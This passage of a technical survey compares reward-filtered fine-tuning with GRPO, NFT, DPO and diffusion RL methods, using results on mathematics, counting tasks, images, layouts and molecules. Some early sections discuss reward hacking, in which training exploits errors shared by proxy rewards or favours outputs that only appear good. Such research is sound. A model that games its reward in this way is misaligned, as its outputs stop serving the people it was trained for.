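Averaging several reward models reduces errors that they don't share. In the first example, averaging four proxies with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25. Best-of-8 then improves true quality by 1.27, compared with 1.01 with a single proxy. If the errors of any two proxies have a correlation of 0.5, the improvement is only 1.12, because averaging can't remove the error that all the proxies share, no matter how many there are.

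Aouad and colleagues cite three studies in which ensembles or more pessimistic reward estimates reduced over-optimisation in language models, including work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on best-of-N. In the title of another of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The image results show the same pattern. For the larger Janus-Pro model, combining HPS and GDino gave more realistic pictures than either reward alone and improved on the original model in all three ratings. Hong and colleagues still found oversaturated colours and structural defects, which persist because neither reward reliably detects them.

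### Adding a reward for realism

A reward that measures the missing quality can help more than additional rewards that also miss it. Hong and colleagues built one, ArtifactReward, from about 200 labelled pictures. They asked an existing vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts and used the probability of "no" as the score. They used an automatic search to improve the wording of the question, without retraining the model. ArtifactReward gave the clean picture the higher score in 80% of the test pairs.

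Adding it to HPS raised the larger model's realism rating from 0.475 to 0.661. The combination of four existing rewards used in an earlier system, T2I-R1, reached 0.593. Adding it also lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.653 to 0.582, which Hong and colleagues consider an expected result of making the colours less exaggerated.

ArtifactReward is still a learned proxy. It scored the defective picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer training could exploit whatever those mistakes have in common. GPT-4o, which rated the results, could also miss some of the same defects. A developer could add such a score to a filter for diffusion models without changing the training loss, but the benefit there is inferred from results in reinforcement learning.

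### Inspecting the selected data

Filtering has a practical advantage over reinforcement learning here, because the developer has all the training examples for an update before it begins. Dong and colleagues could therefore correct the emoji problem by editing the data, without training a new reward model.

Comparing the selected samples with the rejected ones also helps. In the earlier calculation, the flawed feature appears in 1% of all replies but in 7.7% of the selected ones. A random sample of 100 selected replies would almost certainly include several examples, and the difference from the rejected replies would show that the reward model favours the feature.

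The only evidence for this defence is one anecdote about emoji appearing in random places, which was easy to see and reduced a standard diversity measure. Vague wording, a confident factual error or a slightly wrong hand in a picture may be hard to notice and may not reduce that measure. Inspection also can't show that a feature is harmful, so someone still has to decide whether the reward model should score it highly.

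### Collecting fresh human labels

New labels can correct the reward model's errors on the outputs that the current model produces. Llama 2's developers kept collecting such labels during training.

Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer divides a total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

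k · (d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)) = d(α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

Fresh labels therefore add β · d · ln k to the gain. They reduce the loss from moving beyond the reward model's training data, but they don't increase α, so the loss from random errors remains. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain without new labels would peak at d = 4.5, and covering the same distance in four stages would more than double it.

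This figure is probably too optimistic. The law has an unrealistically steep slope at small distances, so it exaggerates the benefit of many short stages. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they note that it must fail beyond some value of k. It also doesn't carry over directly to filtering, because with repeated best-of-K and perfect fitting, the KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds rather than to the square root of that number.

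Fresh labels also can't correct the labellers' mistakes. As Gao and colleagues point out, people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, and more such labels would make the reward model better at predicting that mistake.

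## What is lost by training only on the selected samples?

Filtering discards failed samples, which could show the model what to avoid, and repeated filtering can narrow the range of the model's outputs. In mathematics, RAFT came close to GRPO when it drew new samples from the current model in each iteration, but the model's answers lost variety faster than with GRPO, which eventually overtook it. GRPO did much better than filtering that used samples drawn only once. For images, published comparisons of filtering with DDPO disagree. In one training method for diffusion models, leaving out the failed samples made the reward collapse.

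### What the failed samples contain

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability s. Its output distribution p is then a mixture of its correct answers, p⁺, and its wrong ones, p⁻:

p(y) = s · p⁺(y) + (1 − s) · p⁻(y)

*NFT* (negative-aware fine-tuning; Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this identity. We can calculate either part from p, s and the other part. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, training on the correct answers alone would reach p⁺, so the wrong answers can help only because samples are limited and the fit is imperfect.

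Filtering gives failed samples no weight, while GRPO gives them a lot. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If rewards are 1 or 0 and the success rate is s, a correct answer gets a weight of √((1 − s)/s) and a wrong one gets −√(s/(1 − s)). When the model is right nine times out of ten, these weights are 0.33 and −3, so one wrong answer counts as much as nine correct ones. Failures carry half of the total absolute weight at any success rate between 0 and 1.

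The two methods also weight prompts differently. In GRPO, a prompt's total weight is proportional to √(s(1 − s)), where s is the model's success rate on that prompt. This weight is highest when the model succeeds half of the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. If a filter keeps every correct answer, a prompt's weight is proportional to s, so easy prompts get the most weight.

### Filtering and GRPO in mathematics

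*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with several reinforcement-learning methods. The team included the original RAFT paper's first two authors. In each iteration, they took 1,024 problems from a set of about 860,000, sampled four answers to each from the current model and checked them with a verifier. RAFT trained only on the correct answers.

Each iteration of RAFT makes several updates with the same samples, so by the later updates the model no longer matches the one that generated them. A modified version, RAFT++, corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. It also clips the ratio, so that a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%. In tests, weighting without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT.

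The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 95% on the Llama model. Plain RAFT achieved 88% and 84%. The paper's table has no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

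RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is 0.69 nats if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.20 if the probabilities are 95% and 5%. On both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. A model with low entropy tends to repeat the same reasoning in all four answers, so it rarely finds a new solution to learn from.

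One cause may be prompts that the model already solves every time. GRPO learns nothing from them, while filtering keeps raising the probability of whichever correct answers the model sampled. The lack of failed samples is only part of the explanation, because when Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% on the Llama model, the entropy of RAFT++ stayed higher and its later results improved, even though it still trained only on correct answers.

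*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that entropy also collapsed under GRPO, and that adding a direct reward for entropy made it grow out of control.

Training on wrong answers can also do harm. REINFORCE, which here gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, did worse than RAFT++ on both models. On the Llama model, the change that helped REINFORCE most was leaving out prompts for which all four answers were wrong. On those prompts, REINFORCE makes every sampled answer less likely and has no correct answer to make more likely. GRPO skips them automatically because all the rewards equal their average. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this is GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE. It can't explain GRPO's advantage over RAFT, which doesn't learn from these prompts either.

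### A controlled comparison on a counting task

In *Is it RL or Data?* (October 2026), Lakshya Chaudhry tested whether filtering can match GRPO when both use the same prompts and verifier. Each problem applies a series of operations to a range of integers. For example, the model might have to take the numbers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, triple them, apply further steps and report the median. Every answer is a single integer, so a program can check it exactly.

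Chaudhry trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-4B-Base with three sets of prompts: 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of 73 from the mixed set that the original model solved at least once but not every time in eight attempts. For filtering, he sampled 192 answers per prompt from the original model, removed duplicates, and trained on all the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps and sampled 64 new answers from the current model at each step. Both methods therefore drew 19,200 samples on the easy and mixed sets. Filtering also benefited from a 27-run search for good training settings, while GRPO used one published recipe almost unchanged.

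The table gives average accuracy over three training runs on 300 new problems. The original model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | Filtering | GRPO | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

A single round of filtering barely improved on the original model under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. When Chaudhry sampled at temperature 1.0 instead, filtering raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. But a GRPO run that rewarded only a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. Filtering may therefore have taught the model mostly how to finish and present its answers.

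GRPO's advantage was largest on the hard problems. The original model solved 29.0% of them, the filtered models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers (7.5%), so filtering left few hard examples to train on. Chaudhry acknowledges that limiting the number of answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

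Training only on the curated prompts, the ones GRPO can learn from, lowered filtering's score by 2.7 points compared with training on the full mixed set. He had predicted that it would recover most of GRPO's advantage. GRPO's automatic choice of prompts therefore doesn't seem to explain its lead in this experiment.

Chaudhry then ran three rounds of filtering on the curated prompts, drawing new samples from the latest model each time. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The interval for this gain runs from 0.2 to 6.2, and testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The experiment doesn't show how much, if any, of the remaining 7.7 points comes from learning from failures, because GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times rather than three, used a higher learning rate and had more samples on this prompt set.

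These results come from one model and one family of problems, with three runs per method and a verifier in place of a learned reward. Chaudhry committed to the curated comparison before training, but added the other two GRPO comparisons and the repeated filtering after seeing test results. GRPO's answers were longer, so more of them were cut off at the length limit and counted as wrong. On problems harder than any in training, too many were cut off for a fair comparison. On the main test, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every truncated answer from filtering counted as correct and every truncated answer from GRPO counted as wrong.

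These results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, who filtered new samples in every iteration and had 860,000 problems to train on instead of at most 100. Together, the two experiments suggest that old samples and a narrow set of prompts hurt filtering more than leaving out failed samples does. Running filtering on the counting task with samples refreshed as often as GRPO's would test this directly.

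### Learning from failures with a supervised loss

NFT allows a cleaner test of what failures contribute, because it adds them to filtering and keeps everything else the same. Let p be the model that generated the answers and q the model in training. If q is supposed to become the distribution of correct answers, the mixture identity implies a matching distribution of wrong ones:

q⁻(y) = (p(y) − s · q(y)) / (1 − s)

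NFT fine-tunes q on the correct answers and q⁻ on the wrong ones, both with the ordinary loss. Because q⁻ is a formula containing q rather than a second network, training can make a wrong answer more probable under q⁻ only by making it less probable under q.

With R = q(y)/p(y), the loss for each answer is

- correct: −log R
- wrong: −log[(1 − s · R) / (1 − s)]

Suppose the model solves a question a quarter of the time. A wrong answer starts with R = 1 and a loss of 0. The loss falls to −0.15 if the answer's probability halves, rises to 0.41 if it doubles, and becomes infinite as R approaches 4. That limit is 1/s, the most that perfect filtering could multiply the probability of even a correct answer. In practice, Chen and colleagues apply the loss to each token separately and limit the penalty, because punishing mistakes too heavily made the results worse.

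At R = 1, the slope of the loss pushes a correct answer up with strength 1 and a wrong one down with strength s/(1 − s). Weighting each prompt by √((1 − s)/s) turns these into exactly the GRPO weights given earlier. For the first update after sampling, GRPO is therefore filtering with extra weight on hard prompts, plus a term that pushes wrong answers down. The two methods differ in later updates because they limit large changes differently.

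Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the same problems with each method, drawing new samples during training. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO with the higher clipping limit described above. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| Filtering | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| GRPO | 49.5% | – |
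| DAPO | 51.2% | 59.9% |
| NFT | 51.7% | 59.2% |

Filtering achieved 83% of NFT's gain on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one, so about a fifth of the improvement came from training on failures. But on the 2024 AIME competition problems, the smaller model did better with filtering, scoring 33.7% compared with 32.0% for NFT. Chen and colleagues suggest that failures matter more in larger models, but the two models also differ in their earlier training, since only the smaller one specialises in mathematics.

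Entropy tended to fall under filtering and rise under NFT and DAPO. This supports the link that Xiong and colleagues drew between failures and variety. But entropy collapsed under ordinary GRPO, which also uses failures, so using them doesn't guarantee variety.

All of these experiments used verifiers. Failure is harder to define with a learned reward, because a reasonable answer also counts as a failure if another one scores higher. NFT can handle this in principle by treating a score between 0 and 1 as the probability that the answer counts as correct. But if the reward model scores a good answer too low, NFT will train the model to avoid that answer, while filtering would only leave it out of the training data.

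### Filtering and DDPO for images

When Black and colleagues introduced DDPO in 2023, they compared it with two versions of reward-weighted regression, one that weighted images by their reward and one that kept only images above a reward threshold. Both versions were trained over repeated rounds, with new samples each round. DDPO reached a higher reward than either version for the same number of scored images when the reward was for aesthetic quality, larger image files or smaller image files.

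Later papers on filtering reached the opposite conclusion. Dong and colleagues found that RAFT matched DDPO's aesthetic scores in a fiftieth of the time. In experiments by Anil and colleagues, GRAFT improved the model, while DDPO made it slightly worse.

Part of the disagreement arises because Black and colleagues counted scored pictures, while Dong and colleagues counted minutes. DDPO can learn more from each picture and still be slower, because its updates take more computation.

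The tasks also differed. RAFT's task was mainly to remove obvious failures on ten prompts, while GRAFT's test used a prompt set large enough to make DDPO unstable. In each of the three papers, the best-performing method was the one its authors had developed and presumably knew best how to tune.

None of these comparisons isolates the value of training on below-average pictures. DDPO lowers the probability of those pictures, but it also uses the exact probability of each denoising step, which filtering does not use. Either difference could explain the results.

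### Positive and negative velocity fields

DiffusionNFT, which Zheng and colleagues used to train on five rewards, applies the idea of NFT to images. The method can't use the formula for q⁻ directly because a diffusion model doesn't provide the probability of a finished image. It uses the network's predictions instead.

The method uses flow matching, a form of diffusion training in which the code mixes a picture x₀ with noise ε in a simple proportion:

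x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x₀, which points from the picture towards the noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards. The network predicts one velocity at every noisy image, and these predictions form a velocity field.

DiffusionNFT first converts each picture's reward into a number r between 0 and 1. A picture with the average reward for its prompt gets 0.5, and pictures far above or below the average get 1 or 0. Let v_old be the velocity predicted by the model that generated the pictures and v_θ the velocity predicted by the model in training. The positive and negative fields are

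v⁺_θ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_θ

v⁻_θ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_θ

and the loss for each picture is

r · ‖v⁺_θ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻_θ − v‖²

The positive field v⁺_θ and the negative field v⁻_θ are mirror images of each other around v_old. When training moves v_θ, v⁺_θ moves in the same direction and v⁻_θ moves in the opposite direction. Fitting the negative field to a bad picture therefore pushes v_θ away from that picture. As in NFT, only one network is trained. A smaller value of the constant β produces a larger change in v_θ.

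Zheng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the result is

v_θ = v_old + (2/β) · α · (v⁺ − v_old)

Here v⁺ is the ideal velocity for the good pictures alone, and α is the probability that a given noisy image came from a good picture. Training on the good pictures alone, as filtering does, would lead to v⁺. Both methods therefore move the prediction in the same direction but by different amounts.

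A simple example treats the velocity as a single number, with β = 1 and v_old = 0. If a fifth of the pictures are good and v⁺ = 4, the target is 4 under filtering and 1.6 under DiffusionNFT. If four fifths are good and v⁺ = 1, the target is 1 under filtering and still 1.6 under DiffusionNFT. DiffusionNFT thus takes a smaller step than filtering when good pictures are rare, and a larger one when they are common.

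Like filtering, the method needs only the finished pictures and works with any sampler. In comparisons on single rewards, it was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Wan, Ke and colleagues (2025) used it in *MotionEdit* to train models that edit pictures, with a reward for moving people and objects as instructed. They report that overall quality improved by more than 10% for one of these models, FLUX.1 Kontext.

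### What happened without the negative field

Zheng and colleagues also trained the model without the negative part of the loss, and the rewards collapsed almost at once. They contrast this with language models, where training on correct answers alone remains a strong baseline. They describe the collapse but give no scores or curves for it.

RAFT and GRAFT both raised the rewards of diffusion models by training on selected pictures alone, so the result doesn't mean that filtering fails for them in general. Zheng and colleagues' setup was also fragile in other ways. Even with the negative field, training could collapse if they updated the sampling model fully after every iteration or gave too little weight to the noisier images.

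Their version of positive-only training also selected much less strictly than RAFT. An average picture still had a weight of 0.5, and the best had a weight of 1. Because the mean weight was also about 0.5, one round could make a good picture at most about twice as common, compared with up to 20 times in RAFT's best-of-20. Most of the training signal therefore came from ordinary samples that the model had generated itself.

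Training a diffusion model on its own unselected pictures can damage it. *Self-NPO* (2025) does this deliberately to weaken a model, and attributes the effect to blurred details and structural errors in the pictures. The sampler can then steer the original model away from the weakened one. With Stable Diffusion XL, this raised PickScore from 22.06 to 22.26, which is indirect evidence that the weakened model was worse.

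This suggests a possible explanation for the collapse. Suppose that all the generated pictures share a small flaw, which shifts their velocities by b. With β = 1, a model trained only on the positive field would learn v⁺ + b and carry the flaw into the next round. With both fields, the flaw contributes (2α − 1) · b. This is zero when good and bad pictures are equally common, because the two fields push the model in opposite directions along b, and only the differences between good and bad pictures remain. Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation. An otherwise identical run that kept only the best 5% of pictures would show whether strict selection can also prevent the collapse.

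### Repeated training on curated samples

Even if selection works as intended, it can reduce variety. In 2024, Ferbach and colleagues analysed this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, people see K samples and choose one, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The developer trains the next model on the chosen samples and repeats the process. For very large K, each round gives

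p_next(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z

so after T rounds the original distribution has been multiplied by exp(T · r(y)). Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises until all the outputs have nearly the highest possible reward, and that the variance of the reward shrinks to zero.

Suppose 50% of a model's images are photographs, 40% are paintings and 10% are sketches, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. After ten rounds of training on the selected samples, the shares are 77%, 23% and 0.1%. After 50, they are 99.5%, 0.5% and practically zero. Paintings almost disappear even though people in this example, when shown one of each, choose the photograph over the painting only 52% of the time.

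The proof assumes that the reward is bounded and fixed, that the first model can produce outputs with close to the highest reward, and that each new model fits the chosen samples perfectly. Under these assumptions, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. If all three kinds of picture had a reward of 1.0, their shares would stay at 50%, 40% and 10%.

This protection disappears when the number of samples is limited. If a developer keeps n samples for a prompt and the next model fits them perfectly, the chance that two random outputs are of different kinds is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n in every round. With two equally good kinds at 50% each and n = 4, the chance drops from 50% to 37.5% after one round and to 2.8% after ten. Biologists call this process genetic drift. RAFT keeps one reply per prompt, so a perfect fit would remove all variety for that prompt in a single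 round. In practice, the model learns only partly from each reply, and most prompts never come up again.

Mixing in real data limits the loss. If each round trains on a fraction f of curated samples and a fraction 1 − f of real data, every kind of output in the real data keeps at least 1 − f of its original frequency, however many rounds follow. Selection can make an output at most K times as common in each round, so if f is less than 1/K and the first model matches the real data, no output ever becomes more than (1 − f)/(1 − f · K) times as common as it is in the real data. With K = 2 and a third of the data curated, that limit is 2, and the KL divergence from the real data is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of exp(r) still ends up higher than in the real data.

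This guarantee requires a lot of real data when selection is stronger. With best-of-8, curated samples must make up less than an eighth of the training set. The real data must also be good enough to imitate. The human-preferred replies in RAFT's dataset had a lower average reward than the trained model's own replies, so mixing them in would probably have lowered the reward while preserving variety.

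### Measured diversity

RAFT's results show little sign of a collapse, since its measures of word variety rose slightly at temperature 1.0 and fell slightly at lower temperatures. But these measures cover replies to thousands of different prompts, so they could stay high even if a model gave the same reply every time someone repeated a question, which is the loss the theory predicts.

The entropy measurements in mathematics come closer to testing the theory, and filtering did reduce variety there. Low entropy isn't necessarily bad, since the model may have become more certain of correct answers. So it also matters whether the model can still find solutions it used to find only occasionally. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

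On 100 of Chaudhry's counting problems, the original model solved 98.0% within 64 attempts. None of the models trained on filtered samples or with GRPO did better. The GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%, but with so few problems the difference could easily be chance. Both methods made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not enable it to solve new ones. Chaudhry also cites *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), which tested reinforcing correct answers and penalising wrong ones separately. Reinforcing correct answers alone improved first-attempt accuracy but reduced the number of problems solved in many attempts. Penalising wrong answers alone often matched GRPO.

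The image results for RAFT and GRAFT discussed above are average scores of individual pictures, which can't detect this kind of loss. A model that drew the same excellent frog every time would get a high average score. To measure the loss, a developer would have to generate many pictures for one prompt before and after training, and compare how much the pictures within each set differ from one another.

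## Do the differences come from the medium or from the type of generator?

RAFT's two experiments can't show whether the medium or the type of generator caused a difference in results, because both changed at once, along with the reward model. The text experiment fine-tuned a model that writes token by token, using a reward model trained on comparisons of replies. The image experiment fine-tuned a diffusion model using image scorers.

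Studies of other combinations of medium and generator suggest that the type of generator determines whether a sample's probability is easy to compute, while the reward has more influence on which other qualities improve or get worse. This evidence is mostly indirect because few of the studies used filtering.

| Output | Generator | Reward | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies (RAFT) | Token by token | Learned from comparisons | Filtering |
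| Mathematics answers | Token by token | Verifier | Filtering, reinforcement learning |
| Pictures (RAFT, GRAFT) | Diffusion | Image scorers | Filtering |
| Layouts and molecules | Diffusion | Computed checks | Filtering |
| Pictures | Token by token | Image scorers | Training on pairs, reinforcement learning |
| Text | Diffusion | Mostly verifiers | Reinforcement learning, weighting |

The first two rows come closest to differing only in the reward. Xiong and colleagues used a verifier instead of a learned reward and found that filtering performed almost as well as GRPO, but their tasks and language models also differed from RAFT's.

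### Layouts and molecules

Anil and colleagues also tested GRAFT and P-GRAFT on page layouts and molecules. A layout is a list of boxes, each with a category (such as title or table) and four numbers for its position and size. A molecule is a list of atoms, each with an atomic number and a position in space. The diffusion models for both tasks add Gaussian noise to the positions and sizes, randomly change the categories or atomic numbers, and learn to undo both.

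Neither reward was a learned model. The layout reward was 1 minus an alignment error, which is lower when the boxes line up. In each of 20 rounds, Anil and colleagues sampled 32,768 layouts, kept the half with the higher rewards and trained on them. FID measures the distance from real layouts. In the columns marked "categories given", the model received the layouts' categories in advance.

| Model | Alignment error | Alignment error, categories given | FID | FID, categories given |
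|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.094 | 0.088 | 8.32 | 4.08 |
| GRAFT | 0.064 | 0.068 | 10.68 | 5.04 |
| P-GRAFT, first 50% of steps | 0.071 | 0.072 | 9.24 | 4.55 |
| P-GRAFT, first 75% | 0.053 | 0.064 | 9.91 | 4.67 |

When no categories were given, the best version of P-GRAFT cut the alignment error by 44% and made FID 19% worse, while GRAFT cut the error by 32% and made FID 28% worse. Some increase in FID is expected because selection moves the model away from the data it learned from. P-GRAFT's advantage over GRAFT therefore isn't limited to pictures or to learned rewards, which suggests it comes from the diffusion process.

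For molecules, the reward was 1 for a stable molecule and 0 otherwise. P-GRAFT ran for 10 rounds and GRAFT for 90. "Unique" measures how varied the generated molecules are. The results in the last column were generated without an extra correction procedure that the other results used.

| Model | Stable | Unique | Stable, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.50% | 95.60% | 84.00% |
| GRAFT | 90.76% | 96.04% | 87.13% |
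| P-GRAFT, first 50% of steps | 90.46% | 95.70% | 84.57% |
| P-GRAFT, first 75% | 92.61% | 95.32% | 88.36% |

GRAFT gained 0.26 points, about as much as the margins of error, although it had nine times as many samples to learn from. Without the correction procedure, it gained 3.1 points. Much of what it learned may therefore duplicate what the correction does.

The selection was weak. Because 90.5% of molecules passed, filtering made each stable molecule only 1.1 times as common, a KL divergence of 0.10 nats. A model that fitted the selected molecules perfectly would still produce only stable ones. The difficulty was therefore in fitting the molecules, which P-GRAFT is meant to make easier.

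The molecules also show that early denoising steps aren't always the most important. Anil and colleagues measured how much of the reward's initial variance remained at different points:

| Steps completed | Pictures, VQAScore | Molecules, stability |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 41% | 99% |
| One half | 20% | 98% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 63% |

A diffusion model settles a picture's layout in the early steps, whereas a molecule's stability probably depends on exact distances between atoms, which the model adjusts in the last steps. This would explain why fine-tuning only the first half of the steps with P-GRAFT achieved nothing for molecules. Diffusion allows switching networks partway through generation, but the best point to switch depends on the medium and the reward.

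### Removing duplicates

A pass-or-fail reward gives a model no reason to prefer a new stable molecule to one it has already produced many times. Anil and colleagues therefore changed the acceptance rule. If a stable molecule appears N times in a batch, each copy has a 1/N chance of acceptance, and the draws are linked so that exactly one copy is kept. The resulting reshaped reward for a stable molecule y is

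r̂(y) = α · ln E[1/N | y]

This reward is lower for molecules that are more likely to appear. Suppose one stable molecule has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another has a probability of 1 in a million. In a batch of 32,768, the first appears about 33 times and contributes one example, while the second has a 3.2% chance of contributing one. The rule therefore reduces the ratio of their expected contributions from 1,000 to about 31.

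When Anil and colleagues trained a model on all stable molecules without this rule, it still produced stable molecules, but only a small subset of those it could originally make. The stability check can't have caused this directly, since it makes every stable molecule more common by the same factor. More likely, the model fitted some molecules better than others, and repeated training amplified the difference.

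Developers need the rule against duplicates because a reward that scores all successes equally doesn't preserve variety, but whether they can apply it depends on the medium. Chemistry software can check whether two molecules are identical, and Chaudhry removed duplicate answers on the counting task. Two pictures of a green dog are almost never identical, so a developer would first have to decide how similar two pictures must be to count as duplicates.

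### Pictures made token by token

Some image generators represent a picture as a sequence of tokens and predict them one at a time, as a language model does with text. They can use the same training loss as a language model and compute the exact probability of a sequence of picture tokens. There seems to be no published test of plain reward-filtered fine-tuning on such a generator.

The closest experiment uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of samples and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated four pictures with Janus-Pro for each of about 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, then trained it with DPO on the best and worst of the four, as judged by a reward model. They also trained Janus-Pro with GRPO, using the same prompts and four pictures per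 prompt. The table gives the results on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, whose short prompts are unlike those used in training.

| Reward | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
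| T2I-CompBench's own measures | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

Every reward raised the T2I-CompBench score by at least 9 points. On GenEval, DPO with HPS or ImageReward scored slightly lower overall than the original model. These declines are small enough to be noise, but the counting score fell from 54.4 to 48.1 with HPS and to 43.4 with ImageReward. Both rewards improved accuracy in giving each object the right colour.

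The Stable Diffusion model that Zheng and colleagues evaluated also did worse on GenEval after training on PickScore. Training on scorers that learned from human preferences can therefore reduce precision in both types of generator, which suggests that the reward is the cause. The training method also matters, since GRPO raised the GenEval score with every reward.

In *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used selection and DPO on another generator, Show-o. Choosing the best of 20 pictures with a fine-tuned scorer raised its GenEval score from 0.53 to 0.63, and two rounds of DPO raised it to 0.65. Using the scorer during DPO and then to choose among the trained model's pictures raised it to 0.75. They trained the scorer on prompts built from GenEval's templates, though not on its test prompts, so it may have suited this benchmark unusually well.

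Scoring partly finished pictures gained at most 0.02. Early pictures were too blurry to judge, and late ones were too similar to each other. Partly denoised pictures in diffusion models pose much the same problem, which isn't surprising given how Show-o generates pictures. It starts from masked image tokens and fills in several at a time over 18 steps. Guo and colleagues call Show-o autoregressive, but *UniRL* (Mao, Yang and Shou, 2025) describes this process as discrete diffusion.

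*SUDER* (2025) gives a clearer comparison of the two types of generator. It trained Janus-Pro and Show-o to make images using rewards from the models themselves. Janus-Pro provides the probabilities of its image tokens directly, but for Show-o, *SUDER* had to estimate them with a method borrowed from diffusion language models. Both models were making images, so this difference comes from how the generator works.

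Mao and colleagues also trained Show-o and an earlier version of Janus within one framework and reached GenEval scores of 0.77 and 0.65 respectively. But for Show-o they passed gradients from a question-answering task back through the generated picture. This doesn't work well with Janus, which represents pictures differently when generating them than when interpreting them. The two scores therefore don't show which type of generator learns better from rewards.

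### Text made by diffusion

A masked diffusion language model such as LLaDA starts with an answer made up entirely of mask tokens. At each step it predicts the missing words, keeps the predictions it is most confident about and masks the rest again. To train it on a finished answer y, the code masks a random share t of the tokens and computes

−(1/t) · Σ log p(yᵢ | partly masked answer, x), summed over the masked positions i

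If a quarter of the tokens are masked, the factor 1/t multiplies the sum by 4 to compensate. Averaged over many random masks, the loss gives only a bound on −log p(y | x), much as the denoising loss does for images. *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) describes the lack of an exact probability as the main obstacle to reinforcement learning with these models.

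*wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) explains why an estimated probability can be a poor substitute for the exact one. GRPO uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. The code calculates this ratio by exponentiating the difference between two estimated log-probabilities, so an error of 1 in the difference makes the ratio wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

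Their solution is close to filtering. They first derive a loss that needs no ratio and weights each answer by the exponential of its reward relative to the group average. Suppose one of four answers is correct, rewards are 1 or 0, and the weighting strength is 1. The correct answer gets 48% of the total weight and the three wrong ones share 52%, so training reinforces wrong answers slightly more than the correct one. If all four are wrong, training reinforces them equally.

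The final method, wd1, subtracts a second set of weights that favour low-reward answers. The correct answer's weight becomes +0.37 and each wrong answer's becomes −0.12. If all the rewards are equal, the two sets of weights cancel. On LLaDA-8B, wd1 solved 76.4% of Sudoku puzzles, 58.8 points more than d1, a version of GRPO for diffusion models.

A filter with a verifier would also avoid reinforcing wrong answers, since it would discard all of them. Best-of-K with a learned reward model would still keep one answer when all were bad. Whether filtering reinforces bad answers therefore depends on the reward and the acceptance rule, and the same would be true for a token-by-token model.

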